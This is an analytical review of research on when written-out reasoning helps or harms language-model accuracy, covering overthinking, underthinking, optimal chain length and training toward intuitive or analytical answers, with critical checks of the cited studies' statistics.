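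### What newer models show

The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Besides the two theory-of-mind tests discussed earlier, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* used a harder one called HiToM. Its stories describe people moving an object between containers as others come and go. The questions involve up to four levels of belief, such as where Emma thinks Owen thinks Olivia thinks Jayden thinks the pumpkin is. Qwen3 can run with its thinking on or off, so the two modes can be compared in the same network.

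| Test | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

Thinking helped both models on one test and hurt both on another, while on HiToM it hurt the small model and helped the large one. In other results on HiToM, thinking looks more harmful. The score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at its highest. On questions with four levels of belief, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 19.6% right, while DeepSeek-V3 got 60.8%.

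Part of this may be due to a cap on reply length, which the researchers set at 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, roughly the length of a 2,048-token reply in English, so some may have been cut off before reaching an answer. That would also help explain why Qwen3-8B rose to 70.6% when the researchers stopped its thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Prompting DeepSeek-V3 to write steps, which produced a shorter chain of thought, raised its score on the same stories from 66.5% to 72.3%.

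The evidence that writing out steps hurts common-sense answers is weak. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked models 100 questions that people should find easy, five in each of 20 categories. In one question, the choice is whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 meters along the shore to get a boat repaired. The answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock. Thinking raised the overall score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 77.3% to 80.3% and that of GPT-5.4 from 70.7% to 74.0%. Tang still emphasizes the categories where thinking hurt, including everyday physics, where GPT-5.4's score fell by 26.7 points, and suggests that the models abandoned correct first answers as they reasoned.

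Those categories are too small to support this. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its tables show 300 answers per model for 100 questions, which implies three runs. Each category would then have 15 answers per model, so a fall of 26.7 points is a difference of four answers. The results also differ between models. On questions that depend on the scope of a word, thinking lowered Claude's score by 20 points and raised GPT-5.4's by 13. With 20 categories and two models, a few swings of this size could easily be chance.

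*SyntaxBench* has a larger sample and provides more convincing evidence that thinking can lower accuracy. Its palindrome task asks whether each of 800 strings reads the same backward. With no worked examples in the prompt, thinking raised the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B from 91.9% to 95.5%. With one example it lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 81.9%, and with four from 95.2% to 88.6%. In the four-example condition, thinking reduced the share of real palindromes the model recognized from 91% to 77%, while the model rejected every string that wasn't one. The examples contain only an answer, so they may encourage the model to check less carefully, but the benchmark doesn't test that explanation. Switching thinking on also changes the format of the prompt and the length of the output, so the paper describes the result as the effect of a setting that a user can change, not as a controlled test of the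 written reasoning.

### Thinking instead of looking

Reasoning can also make agents worse. Agents are models that can use tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and reasoning may take the place of using those tools to find the answer. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, built a system of Qwen3 models in which one plans the work and passes tasks to others that search, run code or read files. In one failure, the planning model got a calculation wrong by doing it in its own reasoning, when with reasoning turned off it had passed the calculation to the coding tool. In another, it concluded that an online document was inaccessible and stopped without searching for it. In a third, it worded its search to confirm a strong guess and missed the answer that a neutral search had found.

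These are selected examples, and Żywot and colleagues didn't count how often reasoning replaced a necessary search. In their system, better planning outweighed such failures. With the 8-billion-parameter version in every role, thinking by the planning model raised accuracy from 12.7% to 23.0% on GAIA, a test of tasks that need tools, and from 20% to 55% on AIME mathematics problems. It also reduced the average number of tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1 per question. On AIME, the calls fell to zero as accuracy rose, so skipping a tool was usually the right decision there.

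### Why steps do harm

The tasks on which writing out steps hurts have little in common on the surface, and researchers have proposed several causes. Liu and colleagues suggest that language is badly suited to some patterns, such as the fine detail of a face or the structure of an unfamiliar grammar. Their follow-up experiments raise doubts about the simplest version of this idea, that GPT-4o failed at the grammars only because it couldn't put the pattern into words. If so, telling it what to look for should have solved the problem, but when the researchers told it to use pairs of neighboring letters, its score with steps rose only to 68.4%, far below its score when answering directly.

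The face task is harder to reconcile with this explanation. In a second version, the researchers chose faces that differed in features such as age or hair color. Words should have been more useful here, but GPT-4o's score fell from 61% to 32% with steps, more than twice the original loss. This version had only 100 problems, and GPT-4o's score without steps was no higher than before, so it may not have been easier in practice. To check whether steps merely made the model mix up the order of the pictures, the researchers also gave it two pictures and asked only whether they showed the same person. Its score still fell from 72% to 62% with steps.

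Another proposal is that the steps draw the model's focus away from the instructions. Li and colleagues measured how much attention weight a small Qwen model gave to the words stating the conditions while it wrote its answer. The weight was usually lower after a chain of thought, and it fell further when the steps had made the answer worse. Some fall is almost inevitable, because attention divides a fixed total among all the tokens so far, and a few hundred tokens of reasoning leave less for the rest. The larger fall in the failed cases is more interesting, but it is a correlation, and the length of the reasoning had no meaningful relation to success.

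The closest thing to an experimental test let the model review and revise its reasoning and answer. This raised Qwen 2.5 7B from 57.7% to 74.3% on the simpler benchmark, well above the 63.6% it scored when answering directly. Reviewing helped 11 of 14 models on that benchmark but hurt 10 of 14 on the one with dependent conditions. Reviewing an answer does much more than redirect attention, so the results don't show whether attention was the cause. A cleaner test would repeat the conditions just before the answer and change nothing else.

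*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* attributes the harm from reasoning on theory-of-mind questions to the list of possible answers. It reports that reasoning models searched for a justification for each option instead of following the story. Removing the options from HiToM raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1% and that of Qwen3-8B with thinking from 48.1% to 62.9%, but lowered that of Qwen3-8B without thinking from 55.7% to 51.0%. This is experimental evidence, and the opposite effects suggest that the options interfere with reasoning in particular. However, working through as many as 15 options also makes a reply longer, so the 2,048-token cap could have contributed here too.

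The most intuitive explanation is that a model makes a plausible mistake early on and then builds on it. GPT-4o's false rule about seven-letter strings looks like a case of this, as does its reliance on the climate pattern in the vehicle task. In one of several relevant experiments on the vehicle task, Liu and colleagues replaced the license plates with a plate type, 0 or 1, that always matched the class. This rule is very easy to state in words, but GPT-4o learned the list within seven passes in only one of 30 runs when it wrote out steps, compared with fewer than two passes on average when it answered directly.

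A follow-up experiment used the original plates with different prompts. When told to focus on the license plate, GPT-4o learned the list with steps in 11 of 30 runs. When told to check whether it had seen the same plate before, it succeeded in 14 of 15. With both instructions, it learned every list by the second pass, as it did when answering directly. These results are the best evidence on causes in any of this work. They show that, in this task, the harm came from the content of the steps rather than from writing them out. However, the prompt also gave away the method, and a user who already knew the method would have little need for a model to find it.

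Even this doesn't show that an early mistake caused the later ones, because the new prompts changed the whole chain of thought. To test that directly, researchers would have to insert a false claim near the start of a good chain, or correct one near the start of a bad chain, and see whether the answer changed. They would also have to be careful about changing the chain's last line along with an early step, because the last line alone might account for a wrong answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that the final answer of a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, tended to follow the answer stated in the last line of the reasoning, even when the model had written the preceding steps itself.

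## Can a model think too long or too little?

A model can write more steps than a question needs, which researchers call *overthinking*, or abandon a promising line of reasoning too early, which they call *underthinking*. Overthinking always wastes tokens, and on some tasks it also lowers accuracy. How often it lowers accuracy is hard to measure, because models write more on hard questions, and they get more of those wrong however long their reasoning is.

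The waste is clearest on trivial sums. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked early reasoning models for the answer to 2 + 3. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, solved the sum 13 times in a single reply. Chen and colleagues report that such models used about 20 times as many tokens on this question as conventional models (1,953% more). In their wider tests on mathematics, the first solution was right more than 85% of the time, and the later ones mostly checked it. Only half of the second solutions tried a new approach. The models also repeated themselves more on easy problems than on hard ones.

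Some checking is worth the extra tokens, since a model has no way to identify in advance which of its first answers are wrong. These results show that models use tokens inefficiently, but not that the extra steps turn right answers into wrong ones.

### Why accuracy might rise and then fall

*When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple explanation of how extra steps could cause errors. Suppose a model has to add the numbers from 1 to 7, which takes six additions. It can do one addition per step and write six steps, or do three per step and write two. Using two steps makes each calculation harder, but using six gives the model more chances to make a mistake, such as miscopying the numbers it still has to add.

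Their formula for the accuracy of a chain of N steps is

A(N) = α[(1 − σ)(1 − T/(NM))]^N.

Here T is the number of operations in the problem, and M is the model's ability, roughly the number of operations it can manage in one step. The fraction T/(NM) is the chance of getting a step's calculation wrong, which falls as the model splits the work into more steps. The chance of setting up a step wrongly is σ, which grows with the size of the problem but not with the number of steps. The constant α doesn't depend on N. The formula includes a power of N because the answer is right only if all N steps are.

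We can write d for T/M, the difficulty of the problem relative to the model's ability. When α is 1 and σ is 0.01, the formula becomes [(1 − d/N)(1 − 0.01)]^N. The figures below illustrate how the curve behaves and don't describe any real model.

| Steps | All calculations right (d = 1) | All steps set up correctly | Accuracy (d = 1) | Accuracy (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 98% | 25% | 55% |
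| 4 | 32% | 96% | 30% | 56% |
| 5 | 33% | 95% | 31% | 56% |
| 8 | 34% | 92% | 32% | 55% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 29% | 49% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 22% | 37% |

Smaller steps always make the calculations more reliable, but by less and less. When d is 1, the chance of getting them all right rises toward 37% but never passes it. The chance of setting up every step correctly keeps falling as steps are added, so accuracy peaks at eight steps and then declines, forming an upside-down U. A model with twice the ability has a d of 0.5 on the same problem and peaks at four steps, so a stronger model needs fewer. The peak is quite flat, so in this example a model could write twice the ideal number of steps and lose only one or two percentage points of accuracy.

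Wu and colleagues tested the idea on small GPT-2 models that they trained to add. They controlled the length of the chain with a special token in the prompt that set how many additions the model did per step. As the chain got longer, accuracy rose and then fell, as they had predicted. The peak came at longer chains for harder problems and at shorter chains for models with more layers. On problems with 24 additions, one model got 96% right in five steps, 89% in twelve and 68% when it did one addition at a time. When the researchers then trained that model by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for correct answers, it gradually came to use five steps.

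The experiments on larger models were less controlled. The researchers prompted Qwen2.5 models with worked examples of three levels of complexity and collected 60 solutions per problem for a set of hard competition problems. The best length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. For the largest model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 points more accurate than the longest ones. But these figures come from 30 questions per model, and the questions differed between length groups. The longest solutions may have been less accurate partly because their questions were harder.

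*Critical Thinking* (2025) also reports a peak across a range of logic and tracking tasks, and calls its position the critical length. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives a peak from a different theory, in which each step of reasoning chooses a branch of a tree. Under this theory, thinking hurts if the steps offer too few branches. Otherwise, there is a best number of steps, beyond which more thinking can't reduce the error.

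The main weakness of the formula by Wu and colleagues is its assumption that a single mistake ruins the answer. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, but the formula treats such checking as another way of dividing up the work. If the checks catch enough errors, accuracy need not fall as the chain gets longer. The formula therefore suits a model doing sums in a fixed format better than one that writes thousands of tokens and revises as it goes.

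### Do later steps go wrong more often?

In the simple version of the formula, a model is as likely to make a mistake on its last step as on its first. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that mistakes become more likely at later steps. In their main test, the model has to turn one arrangement of up to 16 items into another by swapping neighbors. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 swaps and 34% of those that needed 30.

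With the values that fit GPT-4o, the chance of a mistake is about 3% on the tenth step and 7% on the fiftieth. The chance of completing m steps without a mistake is then at most

exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m + 1)).

This chance falls to 50% at about 22 steps and to 10% at 50. If the risk had stayed at 2%, the chance at 50 steps would be about 37%. Across the 12 models, which include Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3, accuracy dropped below 50% at 19 to 31 swaps.

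Guo and colleagues attribute the growing risk to attention. They argue that as the text gets longer, attention spreads more thinly over the tokens, so each step gets less precise information about the current arrangement. They think the limit is how much information gets through at each step, not attention's overall capacity, because they estimate that attention could distinguish far more arrangements than the puzzles contain. The evidence for this is thin. Attention did spread out along the chain in the open models they examined, but this accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors. The rest would have to come from weaker attention to the most important tokens, which they didn't measure.

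They also tested their explanation, a limit built into the network, against the alternative that the model was mainly choosing bad lengths for its solutions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 solutions of the shortest possible length. They predicted that this would raise accuracy by at least 5 points if bad lengths were the main problem, and by less than 3 points if the limit was built in. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points, which is consistent with a built-in limit.

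This supports their account less than it seems to. They acknowledge that they chose the 5-point threshold themselves, and Wu and colleagues never predicted it. When they told the models how many swaps each puzzle needed in another experiment, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on average, which meets the threshold. The training experiment also used only one small model. And under Wu and colleagues' formula, a hard problem can stay hard even at the right length. In the illustrative table, a model with a d of 1 gets only 32% right at its best length.

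As further evidence, Guo and colleagues report that a rising error rate fits GPT-4o's results significantly better than a constant one. But they compared puzzles that need different numbers of swaps, and the error rate in Wu and colleagues' formula also rises with the size of the problem. If a model takes one step per operation, and σ equals T divided by some constant C, that formula gives an accuracy of roughly exp(−T²/C − T/M), a curve of the same shape. Researchers would have to compare early and late steps within puzzles of the same size to tell the two explanations apart. Guo and colleagues think both causes probably contribute.

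The researchers also found that, on puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% by reasoning in text and 76% to 94% when they could call an exact solver. For anyone using a model, this result matters more than which explanation is right.

### Long answers and hard questions

A puzzle that needs 30 swaps is harder than one that needs 10, so if a model is less accurate on the longer puzzle, that doesn't show it should have written less. Many claims about overthinking have the same problem. Patients who stay longer in hospital are more likely to die there, mostly because they were sicker when they arrived. Similarly, *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) finds that models write more on the questions they get wrong, and suggests that those questions are probably harder and need more steps.

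Researchers can remove this problem by comparing several answers to the same question. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) did this with mathematics problems. Depending on the model, the answer with the shortest reasoning was on average 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more likely to be right than a randomly chosen answer, and the one with the longest reasoning was 5.4 to 18.8 points less likely.

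The question is now the same, but the model still decides how much to write. If it makes a mistake early on, it may run into contradictions and keep trying to resolve them. The mistake would then be the cause of the extra length, and stopping the model earlier would only produce a wrong answer sooner.

Choosing the shortest of several answers can improve accuracy, whether or not length causes the errors. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 answer problems from the AIME mathematics competition several times. A single answer was right about 74% of the time. Taking the most common of four answers raised this to 79%, and taking the shortest of the four raised it to 81%. Both methods require the model to generate four answers to each problem.

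### Setting the length

To find out whether long reasoning itself does harm, researchers have to vary its length. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, using tasks they had designed to make long reasoning fail. In one task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant statements about probability, and has to say how many fruits you have, which is always 2.

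In one experiment, the researchers varied the length of the reasoning by giving models different budgets of reasoning tokens and prompts ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink". In another, they left the length up to the models, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. When Claude Opus 4 was told to think more, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. It sometimes reached the simple answer in the middle of its reasoning and then went back to the irrelevant numbers. When the distraction was snippets of Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%.

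DeepSeek-R1 shows why the two experiments can give different results. With five distracting statements, its shortest answers were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%. Accuracy didn't fall similarly when the researchers changed the budget, so much of the 40-point gap may have come from the model writing more when it was confused, rather than from overthinking. The comparison isn't decisive, because the budgets only modestly affected how much the models wrote.

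Logic puzzles, in which a model works out from clues who lives where or does what, gave a similar contrast. When the models chose their own length, longer answers were less accurate for Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. In the longest answers, the models often tested every possible arrangement and doubted sound deductions. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and rose again as the budget grew, while o3's changes were mostly within the margin of error. DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate with length in both experiments, which is the strongest evidence here that length itself does harm.

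Longer reasoning can also lead a model to abandon a sensible first guess. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation with actual grades. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study time, but with a larger reasoning budget it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. Showing it the habits and grades of some other students largely corrected this.

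Some errors came from mistaking a simple question for a familiar problem. One question states that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models often treated this as the birthday paradox and began a complicated calculation, although the answer is 1. In the experiment with set budgets, adding more irrelevant puzzles raised o3's accuracy, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognize.

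These tasks show that extra reasoning can cause errors, but they aren't representative of what people ask models. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer on four ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, including the word problems in GSM8K. OptimalThinkingBench, a benchmark of when to think, also found that overthinking reduced Qwen3 models' accuracy only slightly.

Distraction may be the more common danger in practice, because search tools and long documents give models a lot of irrelevant text. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the ranking of five answers by length on several other benchmarks. Without distracting text, longer answers were worse on two benchmarks and better on two others, one with questions that combine several facts and one with customer-service tasks. When the researchers added misleading passages, the models wrote more, and longer answers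 were worse on every benchmark and for every model. This evidence has the same weakness as the 40-point drop in DeepSeek-R1, because the experiment ranks answers that the models wrote freely.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) shortened models' responses by telling them to be brief. It used problems on which large models did worse than small ones, by 40.2% to 84.4%. The instruction raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points and lowered the small models' accuracy by 3.1 points. Asking for only the answer lowered accuracy for both, so the large models needed some steps.

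This is a large effect from a real intervention, but its cause is unclear. The paper's explanation is that large models are too wordy, yet before the instruction they wrote slightly fewer steps than the small ones, 9.1 against 10.5. An instruction to be brief may also change which method a model uses. The researchers chose problems on which large models do unusually badly, so the gain is weak evidence of what brevity would do on other problems.

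On ordinary problems, shorter reasoning usually lowers accuracy. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) prompted models to write their steps in many different styles, such as bullet points, numbers only, or Chinese. For nearly all the styles, accuracy followed the same curve, rising with the number of tokens. Each question also seemed to need a minimum number of tokens, with answers almost always right above it and wrong below it. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write far shorter chains of thought than reasoning models do, so they may not have reached the length at which accuracy starts to fall.

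### Skipping the thinking

Most reasoning models think at length in a separate block before writing a solution. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) skipped the thinking by filling the block with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" and letting the model continue from there. Their main model was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

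Their best-known result comes from AMC 2023, a school mathematics competition. With a limit of 700 tokens, the model scored 51.3% without the thinking block and 28.9% with it. The researchers cut the model off at the limit and made it answer at once. A model that usually thinks for thousands of tokens often won't have finished reasoning by then, so the low score partly reflects the interruption. The result shows that cutting off a long chain of reasoning is worse than letting the model finish a short one. This is useful to know when time is limited, but it isn't evidence that thinking harms a model that can finish.

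With no token limit, skipping the thinking block cut token use by between half and four-fifths, but on most benchmarks it made the model less likely to be right on its first try. The exceptions were two sets of formal proofs, where the model did just as well with less than a third of the tokens. Ma and colleagues can't explain this, and the proofs weren't easy, since OpenAI's o1 solved only 30% of one set.

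The gap on the other benchmarks closed when the model could make many attempts and only one had to succeed. This helps with proofs, because a program can check every attempt and keep one that works. On proofs, many short attempts in parallel beat the usual long reasoning, with a seventh of the waiting time and a quarter of the tokens. A person who gets one answer and can't check it doesn't benefit in the same way.

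After the empty block, the model still wrote out a worked solution, so the experiment compared a long chain of thought with a short one rather than with fast mode. It mostly removed the searching, backtracking and checking. The results suggest that these often help on a first attempt at a hard problem but use many tokens. Developers can also train a model to write less.

### Dropping a good idea too early

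A long chain can contain too little thinking about any one idea. Wang and colleagues describe a reply in which QwQ-32B-Preview switched between 25 lines of thought. The first, which treated the equations in the problem as ellipses, could have led to the answer. The model left it after 411 tokens, wrote another 7,270 and guessed wrong. The researchers call this underthinking rather than overthinking, despite the reply's length, because the model gave up on a good start.

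Across the tests, reasoning models used 225% more tokens in wrong answers than in right ones and switched between ideas 418% more often. Harder problems can explain both figures. A model that has no method for solving a problem will try many approaches, and switching between them is then sensible.

Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving two other models the correct answer and asking whether each abandoned idea could lead to it. More than 70% of the wrong replies contained at least one idea that passed. But in a trial of the method, about 18% of the bad ideas also passed. If a reply contains ten bad ideas and these errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.82^10, or about 86%. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence that the models had often been on the right track.

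Their intervention is more informative. While the models were writing, they lowered the scores of words that signal a change of direction, such as "alternatively", for the first 600 tokens of each new idea. The penalty cut the odds of choosing such a word to about a twentieth of what they had been. If the models were giving up on ideas too early, this should have helped them.

| Model and test | Normal | With the penalty |
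|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, graduate-level science | 57.6% | 59.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hard school competitions | 83.1% | 83.7% |

Every score went up, so some of the switching did harm. But the gains were mostly small, and the strongest model gained least. With the penalty, DeepSeek-R1 used fewer than half as many switching words but scored only one point higher, so most of its switches probably weren't causing wrong answers. AIME 2024 is also a small test, with only 30 problems, although the researchers ran each one 32 times. When the researchers instead told DeepSeek-R1 to finish every idea it started, its score fell to 72.4%.

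Models may also stop too early on the hardest problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models increasingly hard puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The models' accuracy eventually collapsed. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, up to a point, and then wrote less, although they had enough tokens left to continue.

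Critics objected that the test itself caused some of the failures. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. That is 1,023 moves for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15, so a model could have the right method and still run out of space for its answer. Some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking certain rules, had six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Those puzzles have no solution, so failing them isn't evidence of poor reasoning.

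The objections cast more doubt on the collapse in accuracy on the largest puzzles than on the drop in effort. If a model writes less while it still has plenty of tokens, the token limit hasn't directly stopped it. But it may be writing less because a list of thousands of moves wouldn't fit or wouldn't be worth writing, and that isn't a failure to reason. A puzzle that needs deep thought but has a short answer would better test whether models stop reasoning too soon.

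## What happens when a model is trained toward intuitive or analytical answers?

Ziabari and colleagues, who consider reliance on step-by-step processing a critical limitation, trained models to give either intuitive or analytical answers. The analytical models got better at some kinds of arithmetic and worse at some commonsense questions, and the intuitive models did roughly the reverse. Some of the arithmetic effects are large, but the gains from intuitive training on the two main commonsense tests are so small that chance could explain them.

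### Two answers to every question

The researchers started from ten mental shortcuts that psychologists have described in people, including anchoring (relying too heavily on the first piece of information) and the halo effect (letting one good or bad quality influence the whole judgment). Each training question has an intuitive answer that follows a shortcut and an analytical answer that avoids it. For example, when the question is whether you should change your workout routine, the intuitive answer is that the routine has always worked, so there is no need. The analytical answer is that your fitness needs might have changed, so a change is worth considering.

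Two doctoral students and a faculty member on the team, all in cognitive science, wrote the first examples. The researchers then prompted a language model to produce more in the same style, and the same three people checked the results. The set has 2,000 questions about everyday matters such as diets, job interviews and travel deals. Some of the starting examples poorly illustrate the shortcut they were assigned to. The paper lists the same question about a seafood restaurant for three of the ten shortcuts, including the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take or how much it will cost.

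### Training on pairs

In preference training, a model sees two answers to the same question and learns to make one of them more probable relative to the other. Ziabari and colleagues used two methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before the training. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) gives the quantity that DPO tries to reduce, here in simplified notation for a single pair:

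loss = −log σ(β[(s₁ − s₂) − (r₁ − r₂)])

Here s₁ and s₂ are the log probabilities the model gives to the preferred and rejected answers, and r₁ and r₂ are the frozen copy's log probabilities for the same answers. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the loss responds.

Suppose the frozen copy gives the preferred answer a log probability of −120 and the rejected one −118, so the preferred answer is behind by 2. Partway through training, the model gives them −115 and −123, so the preferred answer is ahead by 8. The bracket is 8 − (−2) = 10. If β is 0.1, multiplying it by the bracket gives 1. σ(1) is about 0.73, so the loss is 0.31, down from 0.69 at the start.

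Simple preference optimization (SimPO) scores each answer by the average log probability of its tokens (*A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025). It doesn't need a frozen copy of the model.

The researchers applied both methods to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct. They used about 1,600 of the pairs for training and kept the rest for validation. To train an analytical model, they marked the analytical answers as preferred, and to train an intuitive model, they reversed the labels.

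If the preferred answers in DPO training are usually longer, the model may just learn to write more, a problem that *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) also describes. Ziabari and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o adjust any pair whose answers differed by more than 15 tokens. Afterward, the intuitive answers averaged 82 tokens and the analytical ones 84. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that the intuitive answers aren't short. For example, the intuitive answer to whether you will ace an interview is a whole paragraph about how confident and well prepared you are.

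*HiPO* (2026) criticizes DPO for treating each response as a single unit, so that it can't train the reasoning separately from the final answer. The two answers about the workout routine differ in both reasoning and conclusion, so a model could learn from such pairs to avoid firm conclusions without learning to reason any better.

### Arithmetic

Ziabari and colleagues tested the models on ten benchmarks, and a later version of the paper adds three more on common sense. Each model first answered freely. The researchers then showed it the question and its own response, and asked for a final answer in a fixed format. These are the results for Llama with DPO, with changes in percentage points.

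| Benchmark | Type | Original Llama | Analytical model | Intuitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Arithmetic | 97.67% | +1.00 | +0.83 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic | 78.49% | +0.88 | −1.48 |
| AddSub | Arithmetic | 82.47% | +7.40 | −1.71 |
| AQuA | Arithmetic | 48.82% | +0.39 | −2.36 |
| SingleEq | Arithmetic | 90.72% | +3.65 | −13.48 |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic | 80.50% | +4.90 | −2.50 |
| Coin Flip | Symbolic | 94.20% | −0.40 | −0.80 |
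| Last Letter | Symbolic | 84.00% | +2.20 | −0.20 |
| CSQA | Common sense | 71.42% | 0.00 | +1.39 |
| StrategyQA | Common sense | 67.55% | −6.68 | +0.66 |

The analytical model's gains on AddSub and SVAMP and the intuitive model's loss on SingleEq are too large to dismiss as chance. These results are striking because the models were trained on only a small set of questions about workouts and diets. The size of the SingleEq loss depends heavily on the training method, though, and was only 3.32 points with SimPO.

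The gains from analytical training don't follow the pattern that extra sequential computation would produce. GSM8K problems take several steps, and the original Llama got more than a fifth of them wrong, yet analytical training added less than a point. The largest gain came on AddSub, whose problems need only a little addition and subtraction. According to an appendix, the AddSub problems that only the analytical model solved tended to have answers with more decimal places, while the total number of digits made no difference. The analytical model may therefore have kept more precision, for example by not rounding, without being better at long calculations.

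The results for Mistral are harder to use because several of the reported differences don't match the reported accuracies. The paper lists a gain of 6.79 points on AddSub for the analytical DPO model, but the accuracies it gives are 79.75% before and 81.27% after, a gain of 1.52. On the coin task, which has two possible answers, the original Mistral scored 43.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so a two-point change from that score is weak evidence about symbolic reasoning.

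Mistral's original scores on SVAMP and CSQA also appear to be swapped. The table gives 66.26% for SVAMP, but that benchmark has 1,000 questions, so a single run can only score in multiples of 0.1%. All four changes printed for CSQA are correct if the original score there is 66.26%. If the scores were swapped, the intuitive DPO model gained 1.14 points on CSQA rather than losing 0.25, as the printed score implies.

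### How large are the commonsense gains?

The intuitive Llama model answered 17 more questions correctly than the original did on CSQA, which has 1,221 questions about everyday knowledge, and 15 more on StrategyQA, which has 2,290 yes-or-no questions that require combining facts. These gains, 1.39 and 0.66 percentage points, are about as large as the typical amount a score would vary with a different sample of questions. That amount, called the standard error, is about 1.3 points on CSQA and 1.0 on StrategyQA.

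Both models answered the same questions, so a fairer test uses only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. In CSQA, a gap of 17 questions would be statistically significant at the 5% level if there were no more than about 75 such questions. In StrategyQA, where the gap is 15, the limit is about 58, or 2.5% of the benchmark. The accuracies alone aren't enough to work out how many there were, but retraining a model would probably change more results than this, so the gaps are probably not significant.

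If the CSQA correction is right, all four intuitive models, two based on Llama and two on Mistral, scored higher than the originals on both benchmarks. But these eight gains aren't independent, because the models share two originals and were tested on the same questions. On StrategyQA, the Mistral models gained 0.08 and 0.10 points, or about two questions each.

The stronger commonsense finding is that analytical training can reduce accuracy. With DPO, it lowered StrategyQA accuracy by 6.68 points for Llama and 8.60 for Mistral. With SimPO, the drops were only 0.17 and 1.66 points. For Llama, that means 4 fewer correct answers instead of 153, with the same training pairs and the same original model. The difference between the two methods therefore can't be explained only by analytical thinking being wrong for commonsense questions.

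The damage is also odd because Sprague and colleagues had found that writing out steps consistently helped 10 of 14 models on StrategyQA. Analytical training may have taught the models to weigh considerations without settling on an answer, which would hurt them on yes-or-no questions. Testing this would require checking whether the analytical model's reasoning on the questions it missed had the right facts but no firm conclusion.

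Ziabari and colleagues give examples of the analytical model's mistakes on CSQA. One question asks where a person can find clothes that aren't pants, and the options include a dress shop and "on planet earth". The model chose planet Earth, which is true but not the intended answer. Asked what a kindergarten teacher does before nap time, it reasoned about calming the children and chose "encourage" over "tell story". The researchers selected only examples that the intuitive model answered correctly, but the examples still show that some of the analytical model's errors came from misjudging which answer a person would expect.

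### Mixing the two styles

The researchers trained seven more versions of Llama on mixtures of the two styles, with the analytical answer preferred in 12.5% of the pairs, then 25%, and so on up to 87.5%. They report that as the share of pairs favoring the analytical answer grew, accuracy rose steadily on arithmetic and symbolic tasks and fell steadily on commonsense ones, with no sudden jumps.

The ordering of the nine models is the best evidence that the small commonsense effect is real, since they would rarely line up in order by chance. The effect is still small. If the 17 questions that separate the two ends on CSQA are spread evenly, neighboring mixtures differ by about two questions. On MultiArith, the two DPO models at the ends differ by only one question out of 600, so there is hardly any trend.

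### Confidence

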